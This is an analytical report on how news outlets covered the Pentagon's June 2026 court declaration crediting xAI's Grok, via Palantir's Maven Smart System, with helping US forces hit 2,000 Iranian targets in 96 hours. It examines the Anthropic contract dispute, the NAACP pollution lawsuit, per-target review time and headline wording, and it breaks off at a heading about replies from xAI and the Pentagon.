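# Press and Public Reaction to the Pentagon's Disclosure That Grok Was Used in Strikes on Iran

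## The war, the targeting software and the lawsuit before June 2026

On 15 June 2026 the US Justice Department filed a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, in a lawsuit about air pollution in Mississippi. The lead defendant was xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. Stanley credited a government version of Grok, xAI's family of language models, with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Newsrooms in the United States, Britain, Turkey, Greece and India and critics of military AI took up the disclosure over the following weeks. It came as a surprise partly because earlier reporting on language models in the war had mostly concerned Claude, a model from xAI's competitor Anthropic.

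### Operation Epic Fury

The United States calls its campaign against Iran Operation Epic Fury. The first strikes came at 1:15 a.m. Eastern time on 28 February 2026, according to *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a press release from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

The war's end is harder to date. President Trump announced a ceasefire on 7 April. The next morning General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That total appears in *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026), from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Secretary of State Marco Rubio did not declare the operation "concluded" until 5 May, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Says Offensive Phase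 of Iran War Over as Ship Hit* (2026). According to the timeline in ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), the two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June, two days after Stanley's statement reached the court, and the United States bombed Iran again in July. On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* described a continuing US blockade and new attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

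The strikes were most intense in the opening days. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If Stanley's 96 hours are the first 96 of the war, they ended at 1:15 a.m. on 4 March.

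### How Maven Smart System works

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon program to bring AI to the armed forces. Google worked on it at first and withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, stepped in and built Maven Smart System (MSS), the program's main software platform. A detailed public account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. In that account a strike passes through the software roughly like this:

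1. MSS pulls drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto a single map. In 2024 Central Command's installation drew on 179 separate data sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, search the feeds and put a yellow box around anything that may be a target. Analysts check the labels.
3. A user picks one of the detections as a target. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, by time to strike, distance and fuel.
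4. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through surveillance feeds.

In a March 2026 presentation, Stanley said staff used to do this work in "about eight or nine systems" and move detections between them by hand. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave Stanley's office 30 days to take over all oversight of MSS. Stanley, who later swore that Grok was useful, was therefore taking charge of the targeting platform during the war.

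In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in combat in Iran.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes the older human procedure around the software. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to the units that fly. MSS compresses some of these stages. But the database takes time to build, so a very fast first day of bombing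 partly reflects work people did before the war.

Language models were a late addition to MSS, whose computer vision and data merging predate them. Palantir connects a language model through a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets analysts ask questions in plain English, work through documents they upload and build assistants for particular tasks. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said such models can also process thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. One unnamed official estimated that language models brought a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

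Defense One described a smaller role for Claude. It said Claude was an add-on to Maven, something like a sophisticated interface that helps the other modules work together, and did not itself recommend targets. The disagreement matters directly for Grok, because saying that a language model "helped" with 2,000 strikes could mean that it summarized intelligence reports or that it helped rank what to bomb.

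### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system analyzes information or proposes options and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that chooses and attacks a target by itself after jamming cuts its link would be an example. As CSIS describes it, MSS is a decision-support system, because a person picks the target and orders the strike. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets.

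The distinction depends on who makes the final choice, regardless of how much of the reasoning a machine has already done or how closely the person examines it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people were working in parallel, so that figure doesn't show how long an officer spent on any one target, but it does explain why observers doubted that human approval was enough. One of them, Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies military lawyers, argued in an interview for *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) that AI multiplies "the degrees of error". CSIS disagrees, holding that MSS can speed up targeting without loss of rigor. Defense One thought the war had already shown otherwise, citing the missile that hit a girls' school in Minab.

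### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. When the two sides renegotiated it in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on keeping the exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon replied that the exclusions were unnecessary because mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and internal policy already restricts autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. "At some level, you have to trust your military," said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that crossing those lines would be contrary to American values. The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier may write its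 own limits into a contract than about what the Pentagon planned to do. Neither exclusion covered decision support for strikes on Iran.

On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that obliges Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their military work. Michael was still on the phone with Anthropic, proposing a compromise, when Hegseth posted the announcement, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The bombing of Iran began hours later. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

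OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement for classified networks that same Friday. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the key clause, which allows the military to use the models for "all lawful purposes" but bars it from using them to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and staff involved, and that this would keep them out of autonomous weapons.

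### What the press reported about Claude in March

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that the military had used Claude in the attack. Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", in the Journal's words (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Two sources confirmed the use to CBS News, but the Pentagon would not say exactly how it was deploying the model.

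The Washington Post went further, citing three people familiar with Maven in a report that linked the first day's 1,000 targets to MSS with Claude embedded in it. The News International republished part of the report as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the passage in which "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets" and gave their coordinates.

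That wording attributes the suggestions to Maven and does not separate the language model's share from the rest. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source with direct knowledge of Claude's military capabilities described a more modest role, in which Claude mainly sifted intelligence reports, summarized them and picked out patterns, while people still ran the targeting. These accounts can all be true. None of them mentions Grok in connection with the strikes, and CBS described Claude as the only large AI system so far operating on the Pentagon's classified networks.

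### When Grok could have been in use

xAI's way into the Pentagon's networks took most of a year, and announcements ran ahead of use.

- **July 2025.** xAI entered a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Blaze.
- **22 December 2025.** xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) announced that Grok models would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service, at a security level below classified. For classified work, xAI said only that it "will make available" a family of models.
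- **January 2026.** Hegseth said that Grok would go live inside the department later that month, as reported in Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).
- **23 February 2026.** A defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement covering classified systems, on the "all lawful" terms that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) added that Claude had been the only model there until then.
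- **1 May 2026.** The Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX, which by then included xAI, and with OpenAI, Google and several other companies. A July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists them.

Most of the public evidence from the spring makes it look unlikely that Grok was used from the first night of strikes, although the February agreement came five days earlier. Michael, explaining why the Pentagon had depended on a single supplier, said that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that he could not easily switch on other models. On 15 March Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was still questioning the decision to give xAI access; in her letter to Hegseth, she cited concerns at the National Security Agency (Warren, 2026). Claw Times, an obscure and weak source, quotes the Pentagon as saying at about that time that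 Grok was "Onboarded but not yet being used". On 26 March insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Grok and other rivals might need months to come close to Claude for warfare. After SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had reached agreements, CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered the language-model features of MSS "to date" and that it was unclear which of the other models, if any, would join it.

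This does not rule Grok out. The reporters relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may have known only about Claude, and a model can run on a classified network without being part of MSS. The campaign also continued for several weeks after the opening assault, until 7 April, and Grok could have come into use during that time. But the coverage up to May gave readers little reason to connect Grok with the first four days.

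### The NAACP's lawsuit

The case in which Stanley's statement appeared was at first unrelated to any of this. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, a US civil rights organization, and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in the federal court for northern Mississippi. They brought a citizen suit, in which private parties enforce a law such as the Clean Air Act against an alleged violator. The NAACP's press statement (2026) accused xAI of running 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without an air permit. The turbines supply Colossus 2, the xAI data center that powers Grok, about a mile away in Tennessee.

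The NAACP asked the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order xAI to install the best available pollution controls, and impose penalties. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026) put the penalties at up to $124,400 per day of violation.

xAI had the state regulator on its side. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that the turbines needed no permit, because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year, which made them "mobile" and "temporary". The NAACP answers that a state agency cannot waive a federal requirement. In March 2026 Mississippi did issue a permit, but for a different set of turbines planned for the same site.

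On 6 May the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction to shut the turbines down while the case went on. By then, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), aerial photographs showed 33 turbines, and only the 14 smallest had adequate controls. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that the plant could emit about 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while the next largest industrial source in the Memphis area had actually emitted 743.

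To win such an order, plaintiffs must show that they will probably succeed in the case, they face irreparable harm without the order, the balance of hardship favors them, and the order serves the public interest. The NAACP's public-interest argument was about clean air and people's lungs. But a judge weighing the public interest can also consider how a shutdown would harm people outside the case, which allowed the Pentagon to bring up Iran.

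## What the Pentagon's sworn statement said on 15 June

The government filed the Stanley declaration as an exhibit to a motion, on a deadline the judge had set in May. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the NAACP's case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it "with prejudice", which would stop the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. Stanley's declaration supplied the national-security reasons. In the other exhibit, the State of Mississippi warned that shutting down the turbines would disrupt its economy.

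The government's lawyers wrote that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by targeting the power supply for AI that the military uses. But they also told the court that their reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss" the case, because the executive branch decides whether to enforce federal law and judges should not review that decision. A court that accepted this theory would not have to examine Stanley's sworn statement. He could be prosecuted for perjury if he knowingly lied, but the motion provided no occasion to ask him what he meant.

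Stanley was well placed to know the facts. Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) reports that he had been the Pentagon's AI chief since 7 January, so he held the post throughout the war. His office took over all of Maven Smart System only after Feinberg's order of 9 March, but CSIS reported that it had managed the software's text-based functions since 2022. A language model would be used for those functions. Stanley was also hardly neutral, since he described his job as leading the "acceleration" of the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

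### What Stanley claimed for Grok

The military uses what Stanley called "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, under the name Grok Gov Model. They run in MSS, among other systems, and he listed their uses there as "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), published in The Hill, quotes a longer list that adds military planning, writing and summarizing reports, forecasting supply needs, "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning" (thinking through options as the enemy would), personnel management and medical supply lines. Much of this is staff work that any large organization might give a language model. Targeting, intelligence and planning are the uses that lead toward a strike, and "targeting" could mean anything from summarizing what is known about a site to ranking which site to hit first.

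Stanley also argued that Grok would be hard to replace. He said it was one of four proprietary models "capable of supporting national security applications", and that xAI was one of three providers able to sustain critical operations on Secret and Top-Secret networks. He attributed the small number of providers to "the enormous resources required for initial certification", according to The Debrief (2026), a science and technology news site. The published extracts do not name the other models or providers. The four models are probably Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the three providers probably exclude Anthropic, which had by then been designated a supply chain risk.

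This is the most solid part of his case, whatever Grok did in Iran. The Pentagon had depended on a single supplier of language models for its classified work and had fallen out with it just before a war. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, which the U.S. Department of Justice quoted in its brief, blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". If the Pentagon lost one of three certified suppliers, it would be closer to depending on a single one again.

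His claim that Grok has features "found in no other frontier AI model" is harder to assess because the extracts do not specify those features. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced general-purpose models.) The nearest public hint is a March remark, quoted by CSIS, in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, credited xAI with "some real-time content advantages". He was presumably referring to posts on X, Musk's social network.

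Stanley stated in the declaration that MSS users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit. He converted this to about 1.5 billion words, or up to 6 million pages, according to C4ISRNET, a defense-technology news site. He gave no separate figure for Grok, and he wrote in the present tense, in June. CSIS inferred from Palantir's growth claims that MSS has roughly 80,000 users. Spread evenly among them, two billion tokens comes to about 75 pages per person per day, and the average on the top-secret network is probably higher because fewer people have access to it. Such heavy use would be consistent with analysts feeding long reports into a summarizer, and the figure doesn't show how much of the text concerned strikes.

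The rest of the argument is about electricity. xAI trains and upgrades Grok at Colossus 2, and Stanley wrote that losing the site would impair the Pentagon's ability to "keep pace with adversaries". In a new conflict he expected a sudden jump in demand for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, and Colossus 2 could supply the extra capacity. As Middle East Eye reported it, he treated data centers as no less fundamental to American defense than munitions production. The outlet quoted him calling their capacity "a long-term strategic tool vital to maintaining our technological advantage". (It prints "interference" where "inference" must be meant.)

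The comparison with munitions has some merit, because armed forces that plan with language models need computers to run them, and need more computers in wartime. But the comparison concerns future versions of Grok and future emergencies. No published extract places the computing for the Iran strikes at Colossus 2 or describes the Pentagon drawing on the site for extra capacity. The strikes could therefore be evidence that Grok was valuable without being evidence that the Southaven turbines contributed.

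### The sentence about the strikes

Stanley presented the bombing of Iran as an example. His sentence, which The Debrief printed in full, begins "To further illustrate the uses of the Grok Gov Model within DoW" (the Department of War). Without naming Grok, Stanley then writes that "MSS frontier workflows" allowed US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. He mentions Grok again only at the end, where he offers the result as proof of the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that he credits to the Grok Gov Model.

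The extracts do not define "frontier workflows". The phrase most likely means a series of steps in MSS that calls on a frontier language model, without specifying which one. Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, according to CSIS, and its commercial customers can choose a model for each task from a catalog. The choice is much narrower on classified networks, but in principle the same workflow could run on Claude or Grok. The main clause would therefore be true even if Claude had done all the language-model work in those four days. Only the phrases before and after that clause tie Grok to the strikes, and in the second the Pentagon credits Grok with efficiency without naming any step in a strike.

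In their brief, the government's lawyers removed the ambiguity by paraphrasing the subject as "Grok (through the Department's Maven Smart Systems)", followed by Stanley's own words about what it had enabled. They thus made a stronger claim than Stanley had sworn to in the attached exhibit.

Stanley's numbers are not specific to Grok either. Early on 4 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, announced that US forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. Israel National News also reported his count of more than 2,000 munitions. Stanley's figures are almost identical, so he appears to have taken the US total for the opening of the war and credited all of it to MSS. Even if every strike passed through MSS in some way, that total comes from a campaign with more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighters and two aircraft carriers,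 and it doesn't measure what one language model contributed.

The extracts also give no baseline for the "greatly increased" efficiency. CSIS called the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. Its article named only Anthropic's models as having powered Maven's language functions. Crediting Grok with part of that gain would require comparing Maven with Grok to Maven without it, or to Maven with Claude alone, and nobody has published such a comparison.

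### Whether Grok was in Maven during the 96 hours

Stanley gave no dates for the technology's use, as Middle East Eye noted. He wrote that Grok "is deployed" in MSS, which was presumably true in June, but the evidence from the spring mostly suggests that it was not yet true by 4 March.

When news of xAI's classified agreement broke, five days before the first strikes, defense officials conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult. On 4 March, the day the 96 hours ended, Olson wrote that removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would take months. CSIS quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, telling reporters at the company's March conference that its products "are integrated with Anthropic" and in the future would "probably be integrated with other LLMs" (large language models). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* dates what was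 apparently the same event to 12 March, eight days after the 96 hours ended. Karp may have been speaking loosely, but his remark is the best evidence on the point because his company builds MSS and connects the models to it.

The Pentagon reportedly said in mid-March that Grok was not yet in use. That would be even stronger evidence, because it would rule out Grok's use in the opening strikes. But Claw Times got the statement second-hand from TechCrunch, so its report is not enough to establish that.

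Stanley's sworn sentence is evidence for the other side, because his office ran the text functions of MSS and he should have known which model they used. The Pentagon also had a motive to hurry because it had just ordered Claude's removal, and it could have brought in a second model without telling anyone who talks to reporters.

The close match between Stanley's statement and Cooper's announcement suggests that Stanley meant the opening days. A later 96-hour period, when Grok might have been ready, would also reconcile the evidence, but this reading is unlikely. After the first four days, US forces struck roughly 11,000 more targets in the 34 days before the ceasefire, an average of about 1,300 every 96 hours. Striking 2,000 in one of those later periods is possible, but it would be well above that average.

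MSS was probably running Claude when it supported the opening strikes, with Grok added later, and Stanley probably cited the system's best-known result to show the value of a model that now runs there. If so, his sentence was misleading, though its main clause was accurate. This is an inference, and Grok may have been working beside Claude from the first night. No published reporting settles the question. L'Orient Today reported that Maven initially ran on Claude and that Grok was "already in use" by the time of the filing, which is compatible with both versions.

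### What the statement leaves out

A declaration about a data center's power supply did not need to explain how the military chooses targets, and secrecy rules would account for some of its gaps. But Stanley chose the strikes as his example, and the published passages omit most of what a reader would need to judge it:

- What Grok did. Stanley did not elaborate on how operators used it in combat, as C4ISRNET observed. Summarizing intercepted messages and recommending a building to bomb would both fit his wording.
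- Whether other models did the same work. The passages do not mention Claude, although several news organizations had reported its use in the same strikes.
- Who approved each strike, and how closely that person checked what the software had produced. In the demonstrations that CSIS described, a user of MSS picks the target and orders the strike, but nothing in the passages identifies who did so in Iran.
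- Which targets US forces hit. Stanley identified none of the 2,000, as the progressive news site Common Dreams pointed out. For the campaign up to the ceasefire, the Arms Control Association gives a partial breakdown, in which 1,450 targets belonged to Iran's industrial base, 1,500 to its air defenses and over 2,000 to its command and control. Together these make up less than 40 percent of the total.
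- What harm the strikes did. The US strike on the girls' school in Minab came on the first day of the war and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them schoolchildren, by Middle East Eye's count. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth whether AI tools had identified the school as a target, according to Common Dreams. The passages do not touch on that question.

### How much time each target could have had

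Stanley left out the approval process, so readers could judge only by the pace of the strikes. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about 21 an hour, or one every 2.9 minutes. US forces hit half of the targets on the first day, and the average fell to about 14 an hour over the next three days.

That interval would equal the review time per target only if one person checked every target, one after another. If *N* people are reviewing at any given moment, they put in 96 × *N* hours of work over the four days, or about 2.9 × *N* minutes for each of the 2,000 targets. A hundred reviewers on duty around the clock, which would take about 300 people in eight-hour shifts, would put in 9,600 hours of work, or 4.8 hours per target.

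| Reviewers on duty at any moment | Average review time available per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 minutes |
| 5 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 58 minutes |
| 100 | 4.8 hours |

The Pentagon has not published the real number, so the strike rate is consistent with either careful review or almost none. Staff could have spent more time per target than estimated, because they could have studied fixed sites such as air bases for months before the war. But a target may need an intelligence analyst, a weapons planner, a lawyer and a commander, and the scarcest of them limits how much review it can get. If only five lawyers were on duty, each target could get an average of 14 minutes of legal review. A mobile missile launcher that analysts spotted during the fighting might have had less, because it could drive away.

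The pace of strikes also doesn't show how targets were selected before officers approved them. In an analysis for the Lieber Institute at West Point that The Debrief quoted, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett reported that Central Command "claimed it was generating 1,000 targets per hour". If the system kept up that rate, it produced nearly 50 candidates for every target that US forces struck. Whoever or whatever narrowed them down would then have influenced which targets were bombed before any officer was asked to approve a strike. Stanley's wording doesn't make clear whether Grok had a part in that selection.

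## How American and British newsrooms first reported it, 16 to 22 June

The Justice Department filed its motion late on Monday 15 June. On Tuesday, most newsrooms that covered it reported it as a story about pollution, Musk and the courts. Those that mentioned Iran usually did so well below the headline, but by Wednesday the headlines were about the strikes.

### Who had it first

The technology site Engadget reported the filing at 4:03 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday in *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution* (Moon, 2026). Moon added in a subheading that the government considered xAI integral to military operations. The earliest timed story that demonstrably contained the Iran claim was *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (Kanu, 2026), published at 6:25 a.m. by E&E News, which covers energy and the environment. Kanu reported in the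 seventh paragraph that the military had used Grok "to aid in the deployment" of the munitions.

Kanu may not have been the first to report on the government's brief. *DOJ Urges Court To Drop Suit Against Elon Musk's Colossus Data Center*, published by the commercial real estate news site Bisnow, credits Politico with the first report. Politico owns E&E News, so Bisnow could have meant Kanu's article or a separate one.

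The other Tuesday stories varied in how much they made of Iran:

- CNBC had a pollution headline, but Kolodny (2026), in *DOJ assists Musk’s xAI in NAACP air pollution suit*, also quoted the claim about 2,000 targets.
- Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit* mentioned Iran in its subheading and wrote that Grok was "allegedly used" there. Kanu and Bisnow had both written that the department "noted" the use, which treats it as a fact.
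- By 4:49 p.m. Eastern time the British news site The Independent had a story about the threat to Black communities near the turbines, The Independent's *Trump’s DOJ defends Musk’s ‘Colossus’ data center* (2026).
- At 5:41 p.m. came The Hill's *Trump asks to toss NAACP pollution suit against xAI* (2026).
- The Associated Press (AP) left Iran out altogether. Daly and Condon (2026), in *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, concentrated on the help that the administration was giving to a major Republican donor, days after SpaceX's record stock offering.

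The AP's readers learned that the government considered the data center important to the military, but not that it had tied Grok to a bombing campaign. The AP still had good reason to lead with the lawsuit. The sentence about Iran was only an illustration in an exhibit, and the government was claiming a power to end any citizen suit it disliked, which could affect environmental cases across the country. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, told the AP that the claim was "particularly audacious".

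### How the strikes became the story

The Russian state broadcaster RT had put the strikes in a headline by 2:51 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, with *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, a story that the Iran Herald republished. Control Plane, a newsletter on AI security, also led with the bombing that day in *The Pentagon Used xAI's Grok to Help Bomb Iran* (2026).

The French news agency AFP, whose stories newspapers around the world reprint, followed with a report dated 17 June. Space War carries a copy, titled *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. By 8:06 a.m. on Wednesday, The Independent had changed its emphasis with *Pentagon admits using Elon Musk’s chatbot to launch strikes on Iran* (2026). The Hill ran a second story that day, by Ashleigh Fields. The Washington Times (2026) covered the strikes in one article and the lawsuit in another. The Independent,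 The Hill and The Washington Times each ran two stories on the same filing, and in the second the lawsuit had become background.

More reports followed on Wednesday and Thursday. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026) relied on AFP. *US Military Used Musk’s Grok AI to Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran* (Sheera, 2026) appeared on 18 June in Novara Media, a British left-wing outlet. Military Times, read largely by service members, covered the disclosure on 22 June in a story that C4ISRNET also carried.

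### The verbs, compared with the declaration

Stanley swore that workflows in Maven Smart System had enabled US forces to deploy the munitions, and credited Grok with the efficiency of the result. The table compares this account with newsrooms' headlines and news paragraphs.

| Wording | Where | Does the declaration support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "aid in the deployment" | Kanu | Yes. It leaves Grok's task open, as Stanley did. |
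| "used in strikes" | AFP | Yes, as a loose summary. |
| "launch strikes" | The Independent | No. Stanley did not place Grok at the launch. |
| "launch thousands of missiles" | Fields | No, for the same reason, and he wrote "munitions". |
| "fire 2,000 missiles" | Sheera | No, on both counts. |
| "identify targets" | The Washington Times | Not directly. He listed "targeting" as a use but did not say what it involved. |
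| "helped direct" | eWeek | No. "Direct" implies control over the strikes. |
| "help deploy" | C4ISRNET | Yes. This is the closest to his own words. |

These verdicts are based only on what Stanley wrote. If Maven was running only Claude during those four days, even "help deploy" is wrong, but the mistake is Stanley's, not the reporter's.

In all the acceptable versions, American forces do the bombing. "Launch" and "fire" refer to a specific step, and in the Maven demonstrations that CSIS described, a person orders the strike. An editor could defend "used Grok to fire missiles" as shorthand for using it somewhere in the process, but most readers will picture the software launching them. The Debrief went furthest, writing in its opening sentence that thousands of missiles "were fired by Elon Musk's Grok chatbot". Taken literally, that comes close to describing an autonomous weapon. The same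 article had a more careful subheading, in which Grok "Helped U.S. Forces Fire Missiles", and quoted Stanley's sentence in full further down.

eWeek's headline also went further than its article. The text pointed out that the filing "did not describe Grok as independently making battlefield decisions", which is correct and which few readers would guess from "Helped Direct". Another British outlet dropped the "helped" from its text: in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, the administration "leaned extensively" on Grok "to direct thousands of missile strikes".

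The Washington Times's claim that Grok was used to "identify targets" may turn out to be true, but it assigned to Grok a job that Maven does. Senior officials had already said that the military used Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association. Maven's computer-vision models do much of that work, and Grok's part, if any, would more likely have been reading reports.

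Some of the confusion began with the government. In its brief, the Justice Department described Grok itself as enabling the strikes, so CNBC reported the department's position accurately when it wrote that the military version of Grok had "enabled" them. Fields attributed the same claim to Stanley, but he had not said this, at least not in the sentence in question. She also wrote that his statement "noted" the use of xAI's technology "throughout the Iran war", whereas his example covered 96 hours. The Mississippi Free Press embedded the government's filing in its story, but a reader who checked only the brief would have found the stronger claim.

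The word "chatbot" probably shaped readers' impressions as much as any verb. The public knows Grok as the chatbot on X, and Gizmodo reminded its readers of the "MechaHitler" episode and the sexual deepfakes. The New Republic's *Pentagon Used Elon Musk's Notoriously Bad Grok AI to Bomb Iran* put that reputation in the headline. But Stanley was describing a government version of Grok, as The Washington Times did explain. It is fair to ask how far that version shares the public one's faults, but the answer can't be inferred from the shared name.

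### Munitions, missiles and four days

Stanley wrote "munitions", which can mean bombs, shells, missiles or attack drones, and didn't break down the total of 2,000. Many were presumably bombs, since the campaign included 200 fighters.

RT ran the earliest timestamped headline containing "missiles", although its article correctly quoted Stanley as saying "munitions". The Independent, The Hill, The New Republic and Novara Media all used "missiles" over the next two days. They did not necessarily copy RT, since "missiles" is shorter and more familiar, and headline writers habitually replace words like "munitions". The Independent used both words within a few lines, writing first that the Pentagon had used Grok "to launch missiles" and then that Grok was instrumental in firing "munitions".

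A smaller error is better evidence of copying. Stanley wrote of munitions deployed "to 2,000 distinct targets", but The Washington Times, The New Republic, IBTimes UK and The American Bazaar all quoted this as "at 2,000 distinct targets". So did the technology site Futurism, in the subheading of Wilkins's *The US Military Has Been Using Elon Musk’s Grok AI*. Munitions are deployed to a place but fired at it, so a writer who had already changed "deploy" to "fire" might also have changed "to" to "at". Five outlets are unlikely to have independently misquoted a court document in the same way. They probably took the quotation from one another or from a common source, possibly The Independent, whose summary has "firing over 2,000 munitions at distinct targets", though without quotation marks. The error barely changes the meaning, but it suggests that several of these newsrooms had not opened the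 declaration.

eWeek made a different kind of mistake when it rewrote AFP's report. AFP had explained in its own voice that the government dropped Anthropic in February and turned to Google, OpenAI and xAI. eWeek attributed this background to "the documents", as if the government had told the court this.

The last and most consequential change was to the timing. Stanley wrote "within 96 hours" and gave no dates, but the Military Times story on C4ISRNET changed this to "the first four days of combat operations". That is probably what he meant, but the reporter inferred it, and the article presented it as part of the disclosure. The new wording also makes the claim easier to doubt, because it puts Grok in combat between five and nine days after xAI signed its agreement for classified systems.

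In the first week, The Washington Times and AFP both reported facts that could have raised that doubt, but neither asked which model had been running during the 96 hours. The Washington Times gave the date of xAI's agreement, 23 February, directly before the date of the first strikes, 28 February, without drawing a conclusion. AFP reported that Claude had initially powered Maven and that the government had acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war.

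### What it was the first admission of

Several outlets presented the disclosure in the filing as new. Sheera wrote that Stanley had revealed the Pentagon's reliance on Grok "for the first time", and The New Republic called it the Trump administration's first such admission.

Stanley appears to have been the first named US official to connect Grok with strikes in Iran on the record, and he did so under oath. Officials had already said during the spring that Maven had helped choose targets there and, if AFP was right, had acknowledged in March that Claude, a language model, had too. The Pentagon's agreements with xAI were also public.

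Bisnow called the motion the first reported case of federal agencies intervening on national-security grounds to support a specific data center. That could matter more than the disclosure about the strikes on Iran to xAI's neighbors in Southaven and to anyone planning to sue over another data center.

The Independent's headline used the verb "admits", which wrongly suggests that someone had forced the information out of the Pentagon. Stanley volunteered it, citing the strikes to recommend Grok in a filing meant to protect its power supply. The Washington Times and many others used "revealed", which is fairer, although The Washington Times dated the revelation to Tuesday and the government had filed on Monday.

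### Replies from xAI, Musk and the Pentagon

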